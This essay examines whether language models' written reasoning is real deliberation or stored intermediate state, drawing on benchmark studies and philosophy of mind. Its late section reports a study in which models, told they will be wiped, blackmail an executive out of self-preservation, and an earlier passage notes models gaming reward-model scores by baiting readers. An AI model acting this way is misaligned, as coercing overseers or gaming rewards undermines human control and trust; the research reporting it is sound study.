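To deliberate is to weigh the reasons for and against one's options and let the result settle what one concludes or does. According to *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?* (Paakkunainen 2017), good deliberation takes reasons into account, and when they are decisive, part of deliberating well is being moved to act on them. Someone who finds the case for staying at home decisive and goes out anyway has deliberated badly. Listing the arguments after already deciding to go out is arguably not deliberation at all.

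Calculation by rule differs from deliberation because the rule leaves nothing to choose between. Retrieval differs because a remembered fact can settle a question without counting for or against any option. Text can also list options and reasons but reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on them, in which case it only looks like deliberation.

Philosophers disagree about how much a deliberator must understand. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, distinguishes the capacity to deliberate and act on the result from the capacity to recognise and respond to reasons as reasons. Many theorists think the two are closely connected, so that anyone who reasons about what to do must see some option as justified. Silverstein explores ways to avoid that conclusion. If it can be avoided, a language model might deliberate without any idea of justification.

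A regress argument also challenges the view that deliberation is the source of every response to reasons. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, they would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on forever. People must therefore be able to respond to reasons without deliberating, and they rely on that ability at every step when they do deliberate. On this argument, deliberation is valuable for hard cases, but its usefulness is limited. Likewise, a model that answers without written steps might still be responding to reasons.

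### A multiplication, two job offers and a proof

The usual way to calculate 347 × 26 is to add 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, which gives 9,022. The only thing to deliberate about is which method to use, since 350 × 26 − 3 × 26 is easier to do in your head. Once you have chosen a method, you follow its steps without weighing alternatives.

Suppose a woman has two job offers. One pays £6,000 a year more, and the other is near her father, who needs help twice a week. No agreed formula converts money into time with a parent. She could score each consideration and add up the scores, but she would then have to deliberate about the scores. If she lists her reasons and they settle the choice, she is clearly deliberating. The same list would be a rationalisation if she had already decided on the better-paid job and wrote it to reassure herself.

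A search for a proof may or may not involve deliberation. Suppose you remove two opposite corners from a chessboard and want to prove that dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares. Counting squares doesn't help, because 62 is even. You then look at the colours. Each domino covers one black square and one white, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. If you turned to colour because the failed count suggested that you needed something that distinguishes between squares, you were deliberating about how to proceed. But a program could find the same proof by trying a fixed list of methods in order, and its record of abandoned attempts might look the same as yours.

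### Checking, abandoning and recovering

The strongest case for the deliberation view comes from what reasoning models write on hard problems. They propose an approach, check it, abandon it if it fails, and sometimes change an answer they had already reached. The view would also help explain why more thinking improved results on "intuitive" and "lateral thinking" problems in GIM.

To find out how common these behaviours are and whether they go with correct answers, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some were reasoning models ("thinking" models), while others had only ordinary training to follow instructions ("instruct" models). GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in each response. For each behaviour $b$, the researchers then calculated

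$$\text{lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b\ \text{present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b\ \text{absent})$$

Lift doesn't show that a behaviour causes success, since other factors, such as a question's difficulty, can produce both more doubt and more wrong answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers also had Qwen3-4B answer 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each and compared attempts at the same problem. The table gives the three behaviours that were much more common in thinking models. The first two columns are ranges across six benchmarks, three of which use images. The lift is for text models.

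| Behaviour | Thinking models (% of responses) | Instruct models (% of responses) | Lift (points) | Lift within the same problem, thinking on (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55 | 3–15 | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52 | 4–18 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85 | 4–28 | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Of the three behaviors, only correcting an earlier step has a substantial link to success. That link is stronger in the comparison within the same problem, as the deliberation view would predict if the model really finds and fixes errors. Expressing doubt made almost no difference, and testing alternatives made little, even though it sounds most like considering options.

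The behaviours with the highest lift included confidence calibration, where the model expresses as much confidence as its reasoning warrants. Text responses with this label were correct 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without it. But GPT-4o was given the correct answers when labelling the responses, so it may have labelled confidence as justified partly because the answer was right. The same problem could affect the labels for self-correction, since a revision looks more like a correction when it leads to the right answer.

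#### What counts as a recovery

Nyandwi and colleagues also measured how often a model reached the right answer despite at least one failure in its reasoning. On MATH-500, thinking models did so in 40.8% of responses with a failure, and instruct models in 17.8%. On MMLU-Pro, the rates were 16.8% and 6.3%. Responses with a failure were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a correct answer when the model corrected itself.

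The result reversed on LogiQA2, a set of reading questions about logical arguments. Instruct models recovered in 24.5% of cases and thinking models in 11.1%. Instruct models were also more accurate overall, at 58.4% compared with 54.1%. The researchers think that quickly recognizing an argument's form helps on LogiQA2, so instruct models could skip steps without harm. Instruct models took shortcuts in 34.2% of responses, compared with 20.3% for thinking models.

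Under the researchers' definition, a model can recover without noticing a mistake. They count shortcuts and lucky guesses as failures, so a shortcut that leads to the right answer is a recovery, and a lucky guess always is. This probably explains part of the instruct models' advantage on LogiQA2. The definition could also favour thinking models in mathematics, because they write down false starts that another model would never record. The 40.8% figure shows that a visible error often does no lasting damage, but it doesn't measure how often the model recovered by finding a reason to change course.

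Some of this behaviour comes from imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, a version of Olmo-3-7B trained on reasoning examples corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and expressed doubt in 33.1%, compared with 1.0% for each in a version trained on examples of following instructions. A model can evidently learn to write "wait, that's wrong" from examples before it is rewarded for finding real mistakes, though it might still be finding some.

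The benefit may also shrink as models get better. In a test of image-and-text models on visual mathematics, the gain from self-correction fell from 30.0 points for models with 2 billion parameters to 5.9 points for models with 32 billion.

### Checking in open-ended writing

If written steps let a model deliberate, they should help with writing, where many drafts are possible and there are good reasons to prefer some over others. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without thinking on two writing benchmarks and two mathematical ones. The table gives the gains in points. Only the Qwen3-8B row compares a single model in two modes, while the other rows compare separately trained versions.

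| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.6 | +0.3 | +9.6 | +46.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct and thinking | +0.9 | +0.6 | +9.3 | +49.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +6.6 | +43.6 |

The writing scores hardly changed, but they are ratings of quality rather than percentages of correct answers, so a point isn't equivalent in every column.

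Claude 4.5 Sonnet then sorted the reasoning into types. In mathematics, the models often checked answers and backtracked, and Claude usually rated these steps as helpful. In writing, they mostly set out subgoals and rarely checked or reconsidered anything. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was why thinking had helped so little, since drafts contain faults that a writer can find and fix, such as repetition, factual errors and missed instructions.

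To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reflect and revise. One model wrote a draft, and another scored it against a list of criteria and explained its faults. The first model rewrote that criticism as if it were its own thinking, with phrases such as "Hmm...maybe I should revise", and then revised the draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more writing tasks.

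| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Final drafts only, with the reasoning removed | 76.70 |
| Reasoning and drafts from a larger thinking model | 78.82 |
| Reasoning with reflection and revision, and final drafts | 80.71 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning that rewards good drafts | 82.22 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning that also rewards useful reflections | 83.80 |

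The first stage of training raised the score by 8.9 points. Training on the final drafts alone raised it by 4.9, so better example drafts account for more than half of the gain, and the reasoning added the other four points. Reflection may have added less than that, since training on examples with reflection scored only 1.9 points higher than training on ordinary reasoning copied from a larger model. Even so, the model improved by 12 points in all on a benchmark where switching on its original thinking had added less than one. The small gain from its original thinking was therefore due partly to how the model had learned to think, and not only to the nature of writing.

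The training method fits awkwardly with the deliberation view, though. In the training examples, a separate judge had found the faults, so the "Hmm" and the apparent discovery were invented. The trained model had no judge and had to find any real faults itself.

The reward for reflections addresses this problem more directly. A reflection earned it only if it identified a real issue and proposed a suitable change, and the final draft made that change. With this reward, thinking became about 20% shorter, and a separate score for these three qualities rose from 0.66 to 0.81 on WritingBench. A language model assigned that score using the same criteria as the reward, so some improvement is unsurprising. But the third criterion is the right one to measure, because it connects the model's written reasoning with what it then did.

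### Predicting which research idea will work

Choosing between two research ideas is closer to choosing between two jobs, because each has something in its favour and no rule determines which is better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and asked which method had scored higher on a published benchmark. One goal was to detect cyberattacks in heavy network traffic with few false alarms.

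The models saw each of 869 pairs of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and had to choose correctly both times. Independent random guesses would be right on 25% of pairs, and a model that always chose the first idea would score zero.

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B rose from 20.1% to 25.3%, which is still no better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 57.7% at its low thinking level and 61.1% at its high level. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when prompted to reason first. Mule and colleagues conclude that deliberation helps models more reliably when they have been trained to do it.

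Llama's results on two other sets of ideas don't fit that conclusion. Its accuracy rose from 3.8% to 18.2% on ideas from other fields and from 12.8% to 36.3% on a test set that other researchers had built. Qwen3's accuracy on that test set rose from 2.7% to 20.1%. Scores as low as 3% mean that a model's choice nearly always depended on the order of the ideas. Written reasoning may have helped mainly by reducing the effect of order. This would be a modest step towards deliberation, since a model can't choose on the basis of reasons if the order already determines its choice.

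Training improved scores far more than reasoning did. Qwen3-8B reached 77.1% on the main test after learning from examples to answer directly, without reasoning. Versions trained by reinforcement learning to reason first scored between 69% and 73%, although the best of them beat the direct version on the other two test sets.

The models' reasoning did not always improve along with their accuracy. One version, which scored 72.7%, stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before its answer. Another version scored 71.4% and did best on both other test sets, but its reasoning shrank to superficial remarks, for example that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

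Even a weak stated reason can be the one that influenced the answer, and "more recent" may be closer to the real basis of the choice than a detailed technical argument would have been. Newer methods are often better, and a model could guess a method's age from the techniques in its description. Most of the trained models did favour newer ideas on the easiest pairs.

### Search over stored states

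Someone who holds the stored-state view can accept that models check, backtrack and recover, and call this search. A search program records what it has tried, how each attempt ended and what remains, then uses the record to choose its next move. The A* algorithm from the maze experiments works this way, and hardly anyone would call it deliberation. For the chessboard proof, the text would need to record little more than "counting squares: failed". A later forward pass could use this to try another method.

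Recovery from errors has a similar explanation. In the concert problem, a model can check an answer of 38.4 by working out whether adding 20% gives 48. It gives 46.08, so the check fails, and the model can return to the equation. The text has to store the answer, the result of the check and the place to return to. These are intermediate results or a record of progress, so they fit even the narrow form of the stored-state view.

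This reply is most convincing when a check has a definite result. A search also needs a way to measure which option is better, and A* uses a fixed formula for this. Much of the work in choosing between the two job offers is deciding what should count and how much. The woman might start by comparing salaries, then realise that her father's health matters more to her than she had thought. She would need to store that realisation, but calling it stored state doesn't explain why it changed her choice.

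The two views therefore differ over whether the reasons affect what happens next, or only the verdicts do. As Levy and colleagues warned, the wording alone doesn't show which view is right.

### Philosophers on whether models reason

Much of the recent philosophical debate is about whether language models reason or think at all. Deliberation is a specific kind of reasoning, so a model might reason without ever deliberating.

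Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to different definitions of reasoning. On demanding accounts, reasoning is changing one's beliefs or intentions because of other things one believes. Paul Boghossian adds that the reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, they can't reason in this sense. On less demanding accounts, reasoning is following a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject. For instance, one can conclude "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" whether the sentences are about bananas or tax law.

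There is some evidence that models can meet the second standard. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to follow chains of variable assignments in short programs, using a method that didn't depend on the particular names or values. Ordinary language models also seem to have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable, and people make similar mistakes. Millière and Buckner conclude that the case that transformers reason is still tenuous on demanding accounts of reasoning and increasingly suggestive on the others, at least for what transformers can do in principle.

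Some researchers are wary of treating a chain-of-thought as proof of reasoning. When a person writes out a proof, each step is a key part of the input to the next. They argue that this needn't be true of a reasoning model, citing results like those from the swapped maze traces. But the experiment with false carries suggests that a model's written steps can work this way too.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think, they probably think only by association. They distinguish association from inference by what it takes to change a train of thought. An inference should respond to a reason, but someone who was sick after eating lutefisk may still feel ill at its smell after learning that poison was to blame. That association fades after they repeatedly smell lutefisk without getting sick, or after an experience that makes the smell pleasant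 to them.

Gottlieb and colleagues then consider the ways to change what a model does. Further training on text works like repeated experience, and training on human ratings works like a pleasant or unpleasant association. The third way is to give the model reasons in conversation. They accept that this can look like persuasion, but deny that the model could be moved by such reasons, because they argue that one must believe a reason to be moved by it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

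This argument would also apply to reasons in a chain-of-thought, because the weights stay fixed while a model writes, so it would rule out deliberation whatever the text contained. But Turing describes a person who forgets everything between steps and works from a note. It seems he could act on a reason in the note while reading it, even if he forms no lasting belief. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, so they would need to explain why reading a reason can't produce such a judgement in a model.

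Other philosophers focus on what models can do or on how they produce text. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that models such as GPT-4 succeed at reasoning across many subjects, and that the conclusion that they make inferences "needs little argument" once we see they aren't repeating their training data. Floridi, Morley and colleagues are more sceptical in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). They think the output resembles abduction (inference to the best explanation) but the process behind it is statistical.

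Neither position settles whether models deliberate. A model could make good inferences without weighing options, and a statistical process might still respond to reasons if adding a good reason for an option reliably made the model more likely to choose it.

### How to tell whether a stated reason did any work

One way to test written reasons is to remove them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely lowered performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warned that such text might not be linked to the final output. A group led by Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the Blocksworld tests, has gone further and written a paper urging researchers to stop calling these tokens reasoning or thinking.

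Removing steps from written reasoning is a weak test on its own, because reasoning is often repetitive. If a model makes the same point three times, deleting two of the repeated statements can leave its answer unchanged. A person or a model with two good reasons for a conclusion may also reach it with only one of them.

We learn more by changing a reason than by deleting it, as with the false carries. Suppose a model advises the woman to take the job near her father and writes that the shorter journey would also leave her time to study. A researcher could edit this to say that the job's hours would leave her no time to study, then let the model continue. If the reason influenced the advice, the edit should shift the advice towards the other job in at least some of many such cases. An edit of the same length to an irrelevant detail should have much less effect. The model should have introduced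 the reason itself, because otherwise it could go back to the original version in the question.

A further comparison would separate deliberation from search. Suppose a model rejects the better-paid of two jobs because of its long hours. The researcher could remove that explanation from the text and keep only the rejection. If the model's later choices stay the same, the recorded rejection was enough. If they change in ways that fit the missing explanation, such as the model becoming less likely to reject a third job with long hours, the reason was guiding them.

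This would be good evidence of deliberation in the sense of letting reasons settle a choice. It wouldn't satisfy Boghossian's condition, since a model could respond to a reason in all these ways without taking it to justify anything. The experiments on carries and mazes come closest to such a test, but they altered numbers and search records. In the writing experiments, the researchers checked whether the final draft included a planned revision, but they didn't change the plan to see whether the draft would change too.

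## Whether uneven gains count against deliberation

Editing stated reasons tests for deliberation one answer at a time. The uneven gains seem to offer a shortcut, because they cover hundreds of datasets at once. Sprague and colleagues used them against the common belief that chain-of-thought helps with nearly all reasoning problems. They can also support a more ambitious argument:

1. Gains concentrate in symbolic tasks because of the nature of those tasks.
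2. If written steps were deliberation, they would also help with commonsense and other informal reasoning.
3. Written steps help little with informal reasoning.
4. Storing state and deliberating are rival explanations of how written steps help.

Therefore, written steps store state and are not deliberation.

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 rules out other causes of the missing gains, such as a lack of training, and premise 4 lets evidence against deliberation count as evidence for storage. Even if all four are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because both explanations can be wrong. Filler text, for example, can raise accuracy without recording any results or giving the model any reasons.

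### Room for improvement

Symbolic tasks might gain more simply because models get more of them wrong to begin with. To check, we can divide each gain by the errors that were there to fix:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{accuracy with chain-of-thought} - \text{accuracy of direct answers}}{100 - \text{accuracy of direct answers}}$$

In the 2024 literature review, chain-of-thought reduced the error rate on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks by 11.4 points from 54.5, or about 21%. In the other categories, it reduced the error rate by 0.7 points from 43.9, or under 2%. A 21% reduction in those other categories would have raised accuracy by about nine points.

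Disagreement about the right answers probably doesn't explain the uneven gains, though it may make a perfect score impossible on informal tasks. For it to explain them, the best possible average on those tasks would have to be about 59%, only three points above what models scored with direct answers. That is hard to believe, because the models in Sprague and colleagues' own tests averaged 75% on commonsense questions.

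The same calculation for those tests gives a less simple picture.

| Category | Errors with direct answers (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.4 | 27.6 | 36 |
| Symbolic | 54.8 | 10.9 | 20 |
| Knowledge | 26.7 | 4.2 | 16 |
| Soft reasoning | 41.7 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Commonsense | 25.2 | 0.9 | 4 |

After adjusting for headroom, the gain on knowledge tests is close to the gain on symbolic ones, so headroom explains some of the difference between them. Some of the knowledge gain also came from questions that needed calculation. Headroom does not explain why soft reasoning gained so little, since models got over 40% of those questions wrong and so had room to improve.

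### What the models had practised

Developers mainly reward models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and checking is much easier in mathematics and code than in everyday judgement. If a model has to learn how to use written steps, this uneven training could produce uneven gains.

Rewards for checkable answers can't be the original cause of the uneven gains, because Kojima and colleagues found much the same pattern in a GPT-3 model in 2022, two years before OpenAI's first reasoning model. But the GPT-3 model's training text probably contained far more worked sums than worked-out social judgements, which may have had a similar effect.

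Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested the effect of training models to think before responding to open-ended requests. They trained pairs of small models on about 7,500 real user requests to a chatbot. One model in each pair wrote out its thinking before it responded, and the other responded at once. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, scored only the final response.

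Before this stage, both models had learned from responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without a written thinking trace. The table gives the thinking model's score minus its partner's after all training. WildBench and AlpacaEval 2 test general chat, PopQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100.

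| Starting model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing | PopQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.9 | +5.6 | −3.3 | +5.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.1 | +3.0 | +4.8 | −1.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +8.4 | +13.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | +8.9 | +8.9 | +3.0 | +0.6 | −1.6 |

Thinking helped most with chat, almost the reverse of the 2024 pattern. On MATH-500, the thinking models were not substantially better than their non-thinking counterparts, which could still write out their working in the response.

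Training on mathematics alone did not bring the same benefit. A Llama model of the same size whose reasoning was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored −10.2 on WildBench, while the two Llama models trained to think about chat requests scored 38.1 and 50.4.

Language models judged the chat responses, and these judges may share some of the reward model's preferences. Bhaskar and colleagues found that thinking models learned subtle ways to raise their reward-model scores, such as baiting the reader to engage. But human raters also preferred one of the thinking Llama models to its non-thinking counterpart.

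It is less clear that the reward was responsible. Before reinforcement learning, thinking already raised the average chat score by 4.4 points for the plain Llama model and 6.8 for the plain Qwen model, so imitating thinking on general requests may be enough to make it useful. Reinforcement learning reduced these differences to 3.3 and 3.7, but for the Instruct versions the differences grew from 0.9 to 8.2 and from 4.0 to 7.4. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) used an earlier method that also scored only the responses, and found gains from thinking in marketing, health and general knowledge.

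Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the training questions and the type of reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on chat prompts with a reward model, which was never given a correct answer, raised it to 79.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on mathematics scored 29.9 and the model trained on chat scored 61.2.

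These results show the effect of training, not of written steps, because Yin and colleagues did not compare thinking with direct answers. But the results suggest that almost any reasonable training brings out a model's ability in mathematics, while the quality of open-ended responses depends heavily on what developers reward. If the benefits of written steps follow the same pattern, premise 1 is only partly right. The nature of mathematics would explain why written steps help so readily there, but when they don't help on other tasks, the cause could be a lack of practice.

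### When thinking makes answers worse

Premise 2 assumes that deliberation would improve answers to informal questions. Psychologists have found many tasks on which deliberation makes people's answers worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models, including some that accept images.

| Task | Why thinking in words can hurt people | Effect of chain-of-thought on models |
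|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits an artificial grammar | They can sense the pattern but not describe it | Worse in seven of eight models; GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | Words describe faces poorly | Worse in all six models; GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels that break a general rule | They look for simple rules and miss exceptions | All three models learned more slowly; GPT-4o needed 12.5 rounds instead of 2.9 |
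| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true makes the conflict harder to see | Mixed; GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
| Judging when water will reach the rim of a tilted cup | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | They can't remember all the information | Mostly better |

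The study's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the artificial grammars, compares two models. On a sample of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Guessing would score 50%. The 23-point drop when GPT-4o used chain-of-thought is better evidence, because it involves only one model. A "tree-of-thought" prompt, which has the model explore several lines of reasoning, did little better than ordinary chain-of-thought.

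The task with exceptions shows how written steps can lower accuracy. GPT-4o had to sort ten vehicles into two groups over several rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. When the model answered directly, it got all ten right by the second or third round. With chain-of-thought, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, although the correct answers were in its prompt. Liu and colleagues think its reasoning led it to rely on the feature that usually worked. When they told it firmly to match licence plates, it did as well as when it answered directly.

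The model's mistake resembles that of a person who reasons carefully from the wrong evidence, so the result shows that deliberation could be present without a gain. That is enough to weaken premise 2. The result doesn't show that the model was deliberating, because a program that stored a bad rule and kept applying it would fail in the same way.

How much it weakens the premise depends on how often deliberation fails to help. Let $D$ be the claim that the steps are deliberation and $N$ the finding of no gain. By Bayes' rule,

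$$\frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(\text{not } D \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(N \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we would see no gain 90% of the time if a model doesn't deliberate and 50% of the time if it does. Seeing no gain should then lower a 50% probability of deliberation to 36%. If we would see no gain only 5% of the time when the model deliberates, the probability should fall to about 5%.

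Such failures seem to be rare on ordinary tests. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples of 50 results from Sprague and colleagues' tests, and no sample had an average drop as large as the one Liu and colleagues found on their own tasks. Commonsense benchmarks don't consist mainly of faces and artificial grammars, so this kind of harm can't explain most of the missing gains. People also often do better when they deliberate, especially on questions where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong.

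Gains can be small even on such questions if the model's first answer is already good. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models on puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick mistake. Written reasoning helped, but ChatGPT models solved a large majority of the puzzles even when told to give the shortest possible answer.

Gains and losses can also cancel out when scores are averaged within one subject. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking improved answers to commonsense questions about what people mean in social situations, where the literal reading is misleading, but lowered scores on some other kinds of question, including ones that can lead people into simple errors about physics.

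#### What a fixed answer can miss

Most of the 2024 datasets were multiple-choice or asked for a short answer. A score for the chosen answer doesn't measure the other effects deliberation can have. For example, someone might reach the same decision after thinking it over but be clearer about the risks, or know what would change their mind.

A list of options can also change how a model reasons. Gong and colleagues found that models in theory-of-mind tests often worked backwards from the options, trying to justify one of them. Wrong options misled them less when the models had to reason to a conclusion before matching it to an option.

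But short answers don't fully explain the missing gains. Sprague and colleagues also tried BiGGen Bench, where models write free responses and another model grades them from 1 to 5. They asked models to plan each response first and gave the judge only the response. Planning improved scores only mildly. The models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained gained much more on similar tests, which again suggests that practice matters.

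Premise 3 has also become less accurate. It described prompted models well in 2024, but reasoning models have since gained on several informal tasks, including telling emotions apart, recalling single facts and solving some of the mixed problems in GIM. The premise still fits tests of humour and causal judgement.

### Notes as a means of weighing

Premise 4 looks less plausible when we consider a person deliberating on paper than when we compare a column of digits with an argument. The woman with two job offers might write "£6,000 more" under one and "Dad, twice a week" under the other. The notes keep her from forgetting one consideration while she thinks about another. They store state, and she uses them to weigh the options.

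Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that tools such as pen and paper can be part of thinking itself. Their examples include long multiplication on paper and a philosopher who thinks best when she develops her ideas in writing. The person and the page form a "coupled system", in which each affects the other. Taking away the page makes the person less capable, much as removing part of the brain would. Paper supports calculation in the first example and something close to deliberation in the second, so we can't tell which of the two a thinker is doing just from the fact that a text stores what the thinker needs.

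Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Twin Otto is the same except that his notebook has the wrong address, so he walks to 51st Street. The false carries in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, because changing an entry led to a matching change in the answer. But neither Otto weighs anything when he reads the address. Changing an entry can therefore show that someone relies on the text without showing that they deliberate.

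Clark and Chalmers also claim that the address was one of Otto's beliefs before he looked it up, because it played the role a memory plays for other people. They expect some philosophers to reject this, and the point about deliberation doesn't depend on it. But if Clark and Chalmers are right, Gottlieb and colleagues can't just assume that a model's beliefs must be in its weights. A belief held partly in a chain-of-thought would usually be short-lived, since the chain is often used for only one answer, while Otto relies on his notebook every day.

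Accounts of language models have also combined storage with deliberation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* compares written steps to a notebook used for mathematics and also describes them as a process of System 2, psychology's term for slow, deliberate thinking.

Premise 4 is true of the narrow stored-state view, which conflicts with the idea that written reasons determine the answer. But the stored-state view could be right about multiplication without being right about job offers. The argument assumes that written steps work the same way on every task, and the pattern of gains doesn't establish that.

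#### Choosing an apartment by adding up

The apartment task in Liu and colleagues' study looks like deliberation because each apartment has good and bad features. To define the right answer, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each of the 80 features of every apartment from −5 to 5, then chose the apartment with the highest average. They read the models' reasoning and found that it amounted to adding up how much each feature mattered.

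The results fit that description. Chain-of-thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50% to 62% when the best two apartments were nearly equal, from 62% to 72% with a moderate difference, and from 81% to 95% with a large one. It removed about a quarter of the errors in the first two groups and three-quarters in the last. Rough addition would help least on close choices, because a small mistake can change which total is higher, whereas we might expect careful weighing to help most there.

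This doesn't show that a model would treat the job offers the same way. Adding up works in the apartment task because the right answer is a sum, but with the job offers, nobody has set the value of time with the woman's father.

### Experiments that would separate the views

A better test would alter a stored value and a stated reason in the same text. Suppose a model advises the woman to take the job near her father. It calculates that the better-paid job would leave her with £2,900 more a year after tax and travel, then writes that her father's need matters more because nobody else can help him. The table shows what each view predicts across many such cases.

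| Change | Narrow stored-state view | Deliberation view |
|---|---|---|
| Change £2,900 to £200 | Later sums use £200 | The advice changes mainly where the text treats money as important |
| Change the reason to say that the money matters more, but leave the figures alone | Little change | The advice shifts towards the better-paid job |
| Replace the reason with filler of the same length | Little change | The advice moves towards what the model would have said without that reason |
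| After the reasoning, add that her father has found a carer and ask for an immediate answer | The effect of the news doesn't depend on which reasons the text gave | The advice changes most where her father's need was the deciding reason |
| Across many problems, vary the number of linked calculations and how close the options are | The gain grows with the number of calculations | The gain also grows as the options become closer |

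On the added-computation view, changing the figure or the reason should make little difference, as long as the text stays the same length. In the first three experiments, the text would need to stop before the verdict, because otherwise the model could repeat the verdict.

#### Altering a value

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a woman has five apples and buys three more, and the researchers change the three to a seven in the model's reasoning. The model may ignore the change and write the old total of 8, notice that the problem says three, or continue with 12. Only the answer of 12 shows that later steps depend on the altered number.

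Larger models are much harder to mislead in this way. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), arithmetic errors in the steps lowered accuracy by 18% on average. The drop was 58% for Ministral 3B but only 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. The larger models may still use stored values, since they could have detected the errors and recalculated the right numbers. A fair test would use values that a model can't easily recalculate.

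It also helps if researchers know exactly what should follow from an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses records of Python programs running, where each change to a variable leads to one correct result. Changes to reasons don't have such definite consequences, so tests of deliberation must look for average shifts over many cases.

#### Altering a reason

Reasons that researchers write and insert into a model's reasoning may have little effect simply because they don't fit the rest of the text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this in a test where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. Inserting doubts or ethical concerns that the researchers had written had little effect on how often the models did so. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself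 had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also removed sentences and had the model continue many times, excluding continuations that repeated the removed point. Removing statements about self-preservation barely changed the outcome, while removing plans changed it more. In this case, the record of what to do next mattered more than the stated motive, as the narrow stored-state view would predict.

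The same study got a different result when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. For a group $C$ of similar sentences, the researchers measured

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\left[p(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid \text{text before } s_i)\right]$$

which is the average change in the chance of an interview once the model has written such a sentence. Remarks that a candidate's previous job was more senior, for example, pushed the decision towards no. This looks more like a consideration counting against an option, although a sentence can also state a partial verdict.

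Removing a model's reasoning can affect its behavior in ways unrelated to the reasoning's content. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that cutting reasoning short changed many of a model's decisions about whether to intervene, partly because it disrupted the format the model was used to. With that disruption controlled for, the content still had a modest but reliable influence.

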